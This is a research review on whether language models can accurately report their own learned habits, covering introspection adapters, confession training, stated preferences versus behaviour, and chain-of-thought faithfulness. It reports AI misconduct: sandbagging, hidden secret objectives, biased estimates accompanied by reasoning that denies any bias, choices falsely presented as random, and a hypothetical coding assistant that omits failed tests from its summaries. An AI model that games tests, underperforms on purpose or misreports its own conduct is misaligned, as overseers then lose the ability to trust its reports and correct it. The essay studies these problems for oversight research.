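Shenoy and colleagues also looked inside a copy of the model that had learned to attach a safety warning to every sentence. When they asked it about itself without an adapter, words related to the habit appeared in its middle layers but faded before the last ones. With a rank-1 adapter, those words lasted through the final layers and reached the answer. Single-layer adapters worked less well when placed beyond the middle of the model, perhaps because too few layers remained to use the information. This fits Atkinson's finding that preferences stored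 in late layers are hard to report. But the safety habit had no trigger, so the experiment shows latent access only to a habit that can leave traces in any conversation.

In a small experiment in *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, steering a model with a vector for the role of a spy matched the adapter's detection rate. The vector came from unrelated role-play, so again it can't have supplied the content. But a model can display a habit while talking about itself without reporting it. One copy had learned to structure every explanation as a circular journey. When the steered copy was asked whether anything about its answers was unusual, it described conversation as a journey that comes "full circle", but it may just have been displaying the habit.

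Kutsyk and Zieliński also had to keep their adapter from making the model perform a behaviour when it should report it. Keeping the behaviour's direction active can, on its own, make a model reply in French instead of saying that it switches to French, so they added a penalty that keeps the answer in coherent English. The reports disappeared when they replaced the behaviour's direction with a comparable random one, so the content of the reports depended on something specific in the fine-tuned model.

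Models seem to have weaker access to behaviours planted before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues planted two behaviours from AuditBench: flattering Anthropic researchers and writing code that merely returns the answers a test expects. When they planted these after training the adapter, models described them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviours were already in the model from which the team made all the training copies, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Without an adapter, both rates were 0%.

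The fall is understandable because every copy had the older behaviour but the correct answers never mentioned it, so training in effect taught the adapter to leave it out. The behaviour still came up in 8 to 10% of answers, which is evidence of some general ability to report. A developer might avoid the problem by building the adapter from an early checkpoint and attaching it to later ones, so that the adapter hasn't been trained to leave out drives that develop later. But months of full training change a model far more than planting a small habit does, so the adapter might stop working on later checkpoints.

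It is also unclear what the adapters report. Shenoy and colleagues trained on every copy, including some in the rare-habit category that never showed their habit in testing. For those copies, the description treated as correct matched the training data but not the copy's behaviour. An adapter could learn from such examples to detect what somebody tried to teach a model, whether or not the model learned it. If the coding assistant had been trained on thousands of doctored summaries without changing its behaviour, it might still report a habit it didn't have.

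*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) raises the problem of causal bypassing, in which a model trained to report an internal signal, such as a neuron's activation, gives accurate reports that are not caused by that signal. The paper calls a report faithful only if it passes a second test in addition to being accurate on new text. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in the strict sense.

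### What a false alarm costs

Introspection adapters often report habits that a model doesn't have. Every copy of the model in the training set had a habit to report, so "nothing unusual" was never the right answer. When Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to the original model, many of the habits it reported came from the training set.

The two models that underperformed on purpose show how little one report can mean. The UK AI Security Institute had built them for a contest in which ten detection methods failed. Deliberate underperformance is called *sandbagging*, and with the adapter, these models claimed some form of it in 33.0% of answers. Comparable AuditBench models, which don't sandbag, claimed it in 15.8%. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that her model sandbags, and it makes the claim once. The probability becomes

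$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.330}{0.01 \times 0.330 + 0.99 \times 0.158} \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2%.

By asking 100 times, the engineer would learn how often her model makes the claim, but not why. If 33 answers made the claim and each were independent evidence, the probability would rise to about 99%. But the answers all come from the same weights and the same adapter, so whatever causes one false answer will probably cause others. In two of Kutsyk and Zieliński's tests, at least 99% of the adapter's answers were confident inventions.

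She needs to know how many models that don't sandbag make the claim that often. If one in ten does, and every sandbagging model does, then 33 claims in 100 answers raise her estimate that the model is sandbagging from 1% to only about 9%. Shenoy and colleagues had only two sandbagging models and no harmless 70-billion-parameter models for comparison. They warn that a broader comparison might show more variation, and that the adapter may have responded to an incidental similarity between these models and its training examples.

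The mix of training copies also affects what an adapter reports. Including copies that played harmless roles cut the average rate of correct reports on the AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suggest that training on so many harmless copies made the adapter less likely to report harm. If so, some reports that look like self-knowledge partly reflect what models usually reported in the training data.

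Across eight models, one of which had no hidden habit, 29% of the answers from Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter described a behaviour the model did not have, compared with 59% for Shenoy's. Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter needs the fine-tuning data of the model it examines, but it can report tendencies that someone reading the data might miss. For a model trained only on false trivia answers, the judge classed 420 of its 500 reports as describing a general tendency to give false information. Human raters agreed with only about 30% of such classifications across their sample, so the true number is probably much lower. Shenoy's adapter produced no reports of a general tendency for that model.

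A high rate of false alarms matters less when each one is easy to check. Suppose an adapter gave the engineer a list of ten suspected habits, and one was that the assistant's summaries omit failed tests. She could check that in an afternoon by comparing summaries with test logs. A report that the assistant would misuse control of the payroll would be much harder to check.

### Changes nobody planted

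Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested adapters on changes that may not have been intended. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that people had published for their own purposes, and measured whether each complied with harmful requests more or less than the model it was fine-tuned from. They then trained adapters to make each model report whether it had become safer, riskier or neither on a given subject, such as cyberattacks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models not used to train the adapters.

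| Method | Qwen, familiar subjects | Qwen, new subjects | Gemma, familiar subjects | Gemma, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model plainly | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Standard adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| Adapter that processes the fine-tuning change separately | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

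Asking plainly scored below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. The standard adapter scored far higher, but it beat the fixed answer in only one column. It compares better on a score that weights safer, riskier and unchanged models equally, because a fixed answer never identifies the less common kinds. The redesigned adapter beat the fixed answer in every column, though by less than a point for Gemma on new subjects.

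These results are closer to a developer's situation than any test with a planted habit, but they are much less impressive. The question also named the subject, so the models only had to report the direction of the change. Yoshida and colleagues concede that classification alone shows no clear practical advantage over a probe. With an adapter, a model can also write a full report on how it changed, which a probe can't do. These reports were much better than those from models without an adapter.

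### Training a model to admit what it knows

Self-report fine-tuning trains models to be candid. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gives a wrong answer and then admits it was false when the user asks. In the others, it gives the right answer and confirms it.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective in the system prompt and instructions not to reveal it. In one task, it had to tutor a user while getting them to receive a suspicious link. When asked afterwards whether it had hidden goals, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The retrained model's answers distinguished tasks with a secret objective from tasks without one almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of reported cases that are real,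 and 1 is perfect). Under further questioning, the retrained model revealed 28 to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

Surprisingly, admitting mistakes about biology carried over to admitting sabotage. But the objective was already explicit in the prompt, which the model could read during the interview, so its access to the objective was never in doubt. The model also reported its assigned objectives whether or not it had achieved them, so its confessions described its instructions rather than its conduct. The coding assistant has no instruction to hide failed tests, so however honest it became, it would have no written objective to report in this kind of interview.

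In a follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues used hard questions on which the model was confidently wrong. Most of the gain in honesty about secret objectives disappeared when they trained the model to call its wrong answers false, which they were, and came back when they trained it to call them true, which it believed. The method teaches a model to say what it believes, so it can't correct a false belief that the model has about itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to pursue an objective from examples without being able to describe it.

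In OpenAI's confessions method, GPT-5 spent a quarter of its training episodes performing a task and then reporting any violations of the company's policies, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. A separate model judged the report, and GPT-5 was rewarded only for the report's accuracy, even if it had broken a rule. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* adds that a confession covers how well the model followed explicit and implicit instructions, whether it cut corners, and what it was unsure about.

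The tests tempted GPT-5 to invent obscure facts or cheat on impossible problems, and the version trained to confess did so far more often than the default one. In every case, the misconduct was in the answer the model had just given. ML Safety Newsletter attributes every observed failure to confess to confusion rather than concealment. If that is right, more training in honesty would not have fixed those failures. The newsletter also warns that developers who use confessions to train away bad behaviour may select for models that misbehave and hide it, which is why OpenAI keeps confession training separate from training on the tasks themselves.

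The coding assistant could confess to omitting failed tests just by rereading the test log, without any access to its deadline habit. The engineer would not hear of the habit until the first time it affected a user. Flattery is harder to confess to this way, because the conversation doesn't show what the assistant would have said if a junior colleague had submitted the same design.

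## Self-reports and behaviour in models without implanted drives

A researcher who plants a habit usually trains it with thousands of consistent examples and knows what the model ought to report. The coding assistant picked up its habits from rewards scattered among millions of unrelated examples. Drives that arise this way may be weaker and may vary more between conversations. Some may also form early in training, which seems to make them harder for reporting adapters to bring out. Success with planted habits therefore doesn't show that a developer can trust what an ordinary model reports about its drives.

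When a model has no implanted drives, nobody knows in advance what an accurate self-report would be, so researchers have to measure the model's behaviour and compare it with the model's self-reports.

### Stated preferences and later behaviour

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether five leading models act on the preferences they state. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, asked each model which it preferred in every pairing of 72 entities that a user might donate to, and used the answers to rank them. In separate queries, the models ranked 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model, so the stated preferences were very stable.

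The models' stated preferences also predicted their advice. When a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to, the recommendations correlated with those preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. These results are less impressive than they look, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt for the paired choices also told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences.

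In a harder test, the researchers checked whether models work better for entities they like. They gave the models yes-or-no reading questions and said that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity would benefit, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. Even in the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred.

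On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect of preference, but they note that these tests could have missed a small one, such as slightly worse work for some users. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.6 points would require roughly 42,000 independent answers per group at similar accuracy, and the larger of the two tests had 1,325.

The models' refusals are more revealing because the models gave reasons for them. All five models refused more often to give donation advice when the choice involved entities they liked less. One model said in 87 to 94% of its refusals that it had to stay neutral, but a neutral adviser would refuse equally often whoever stood to gain. In the reading task, another model refused more often when a less preferred entity would benefit, and in those cases it was also more likely to say that answering would be cheating, though a real objection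 to cheating should not depend on who benefits.

In the reading task, models did mention a preference in some refusals. Two models were more likely to say they didn't support an entity if they liked it less. All five models could say which entities they preferred, but they only sometimes disclosed the effect of those preferences when giving reasons for refusing.

### Specific questions and separate conversations

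Questionnaires often fail to predict what a model does. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, investigated whether the questions or the models cause this. They gave 11 models the Big Five inventory, which covers broad personality traits such as conscientiousness. They also used a questionnaire about specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a card game.

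The models then completed four tasks, either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a new one. For each model and task, the researchers varied the sampling settings, the system prompt and the policy that the questionnaire described. This gave about 54 pairs of self-reports and behaviour, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two. The table shows the averages for the specific questionnaire. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one kind of session predicted its behaviour in the other.

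| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Repeatability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

On the first three tasks, the strongest correlations between Big Five traits and behaviour in the same conversation were only 0.06 to 0.07. People show a similar contrast. Their broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while their specific intentions correlate at about 0.47 on average. This further supports asking specific questions.

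Asking a model about its behaviour in the same conversation as the behavioural test can create agreement between the two, because a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to adopt it. This probably explains the result for sycophancy. The models' sycophantic behaviour was not consistent between the two kinds of session, so the questionnaire had no stable tendency to detect. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for safety tests. In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across the tasks. Assigning personas made the models' self-reports more consistent but did not restore the correlation in any of the other nine models.

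The negative figures for implicit bias mean that a model showed more stereotyped behaviour in the runs where it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. The researchers count this as agreement with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same pattern. The report is stable but misleading, so an engineer could use it only if she already knew that a stronger stated intention went with more stereotyped behaviour.

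These correlations measure whether reports and behaviour change together within one model, but not whether the reported levels are accurate. A model that always understated its sycophancy by the same amount could still have a correlation of 1. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) instead compares 25 models, using scenarios built from the questionnaire's own statements. The self-reports often failed to predict which models would show a trait more strongly. Specific questions therefore help in some cases but don't guarantee an accurate report.

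Models describe even harmless traits poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' self-reports with human ratings of their behaviour and finds an average correlation of 0.09. The human ratings agreed well enough with ratings from other models (0.51) that a strong relationship between self-reports and behaviour should have been visible. Models' reports of their own wordiness barely predicted how many words they wrote (0.12). Models have no obvious reason to hide that they are wordy, so they seem more likely to lack access to this information than to be concealing it.

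### Whether a model describes itself or assistants in general

A model's self-report may be accurate yet contain nothing specific to that model. The main experiment in *Strangers to Themselves* tests for this across nine sets of behavioural tests and 12 model configurations. For example, it measures how often Llama 3.3 70B abandons a correct answer in each subject when a user pushes back. When the researchers asked the model to predict these rates, it answered 0% for every subject.

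| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

Models' predictions of their own behaviour improved when they saw the questions, but not because they were asked about themselves. With the questions visible, their predictions fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 and 0.27). The newest and largest models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

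A model can show self-knowledge only where its behaviour differs from that of other models. Nearly all the measurable variation was common to the models on tests of school subjects, but specific to each model on two tests of how agents follow a company's policies. On those two tests, models predicted their own behaviour better when asked about themselves (0.11 and 0.22) than when asked about agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour about as well (0.24 and 0.21), so this advantage is poor evidence of self-knowledge.

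The paper suggests that a model computes a single answer as it writes it, but never computes how often it behaves a certain way across many situations, so that rate would exist only as a policy in its weights. This is close to the pessimists' second premise, and it would explain why the coding assistant couldn't say how often it leaves out failed tests. But it can't always prevent a model from reporting its tendencies, because the larger Qwen model in the shopping experiments learned to report preferences that governed many separate choices.

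The form of the question also matters. When models could not see the test items, they did better at saying which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour (0.22) than at stating a rate (0.04). Evidence from people's predictions of their own implicit attitudes also favoured asking for comparisons.

### Influences that a model doesn't mention

Researchers can also check whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they look for the hint in its reasoning.

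*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the best-known result, from Chen and colleagues (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 open models and found an average acknowledgement rate of 69.7%, with individual models between 39.7% and 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test. He attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Classifying the same answers a second way raised the overall average to 82.6%, so a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

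Among the hints, models acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5%. They were less open about social pressure than about rule-breaking. If that holds more widely, the coding assistant would probably leave its flattery of lead architects out of its self-reports.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer. For instance, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an argument, which it then follows and writes out accurately. An engineer still needs to know about the hint, because she can't predict from the argument alone when the model will change its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models also leave biases unmentioned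 when they respond to naturally worded questions with no planted hints.

Sometimes a model gives a complete explanation that doesn't match what it did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

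The model had no incentive to hide how it does arithmetic. It had presumably learned the school method from human-written text and developed its own method because that helped it predict the right digits. The model clearly used a heuristic that it didn't describe, but the question was about how it computes rather than what it tends to do.

### Answers that favour the model's own values

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, studied a tendency closer to the ones that worry developers. They asked models for quantities that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt asked for the most accurate estimate, but added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median answer when the prompt didn't mention a donation, and the researchers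 varied which side was the good one. If $p$ is the share of estimates on the good side, the bias is

$$2(p - 0.5).$$

A model that ignored the donation would score 0. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means about 90% of their estimates fell on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

In one case, Opus 4.6 had to give an answer below 40 million to help the good cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, it started at 54 million and moved down to 48 million, which it called "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". It then moved to 41 million and finally answered 36 million. A Qwen model, by contrast, wrote that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause.

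The researchers can't tell whether any single answer was biased, so they use the overall distribution of answers to estimate how many must have been. They then attribute as much of the bias as possible to answers that admitted it. Even so, a large share of the Claude models' biased answers came with reasoning that denied any influence. Anthropic's recent model cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe these models' faithfulness and honesty as high overall, with some exceptions. Betley and colleagues found violations in most of their own tests, which suggests that the standard tests miss this kind of bias.

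In another experiment, researchers asked models to rate leisure activities and then, in a new conversation, to choose between two activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. When the researchers gave it a clock reading to use as a source of randomness, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often decided how to interpret the reading only after seeing it. With a simulated coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. Models usually presented their choices as random.

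GPT-5.5 could therefore report its preferences when asked directly, but it gave a misleading account of how it chose. A developer could have predicted most of the effect by asking what it liked, but would have missed the effect by asking only whether it had chosen at random. Asking about preferences might also work for the coding assistant if it could say which summaries it prefers, even though it denies that its preferences affect what it includes.

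Betley and colleagues developed most of these tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies. Some of the biases are also small, and a model with weak preferences would appear unbiased even if it disclosed little.

### What a mismatch can show

Observation can show that a model's self-report is wrong, but usually not why. The model may lack access to its behaviour, it may have access but not be candid, or it may repeat a standard self-description learned in training, whatever it does. Betley and colleagues face this problem with the donation bets. They point out that a model able to reflect on its reasoning should notice that it keeps adjusting the estimate, so it is either unaware of what it is doing or dishonest about it.

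Comparing a model's reasoning with its final answer can sometimes show that the model had access to information it left out of the answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, but never in the final answer. However, the prompt had asked the model only to select an option, so it may have left out the hint to be brief rather than to conceal it.

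In *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On one set of tests, they denied that any named model would misbehave, including models other than themselves, but gave varied answers about unnamed agents. This pattern looks more like a learned way of talking about AI products than an attempt by the models to protect themselves.

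In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), researchers altered the internal representations of several models. Changes based on descriptions of risk attitudes or personality clearly shifted self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but clearly shifted behaviour in none. Changes based on the model's own choices did roughly the reverse. The split between self-reports and behaviour that Weckauff and colleagues suspected in harmful fine-tuned models may therefore also exist in models that haven't been made harmful. Self-reports and behaviour aren't completely separate, though, because instructions about the task often affected both.

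Ordinary models also lack the control that makes experiments with planted habits so useful. Nobody has a copy of the coding assistant that went through the same training without acquiring its deadline habit. If the assistant admits to leaving out failed tests, the engineer can't tell how often it would admit this without the habit.

The best substitute is to ask other assistants the same question and measure how often their summaries hide failures near deadlines. If only the assistants that hide failures say they do, their reports probably contain some information about their own behaviour. If all of them say they do, the engineer has learned only what assistants believe about assistants in general, and she still has to read the test logs.
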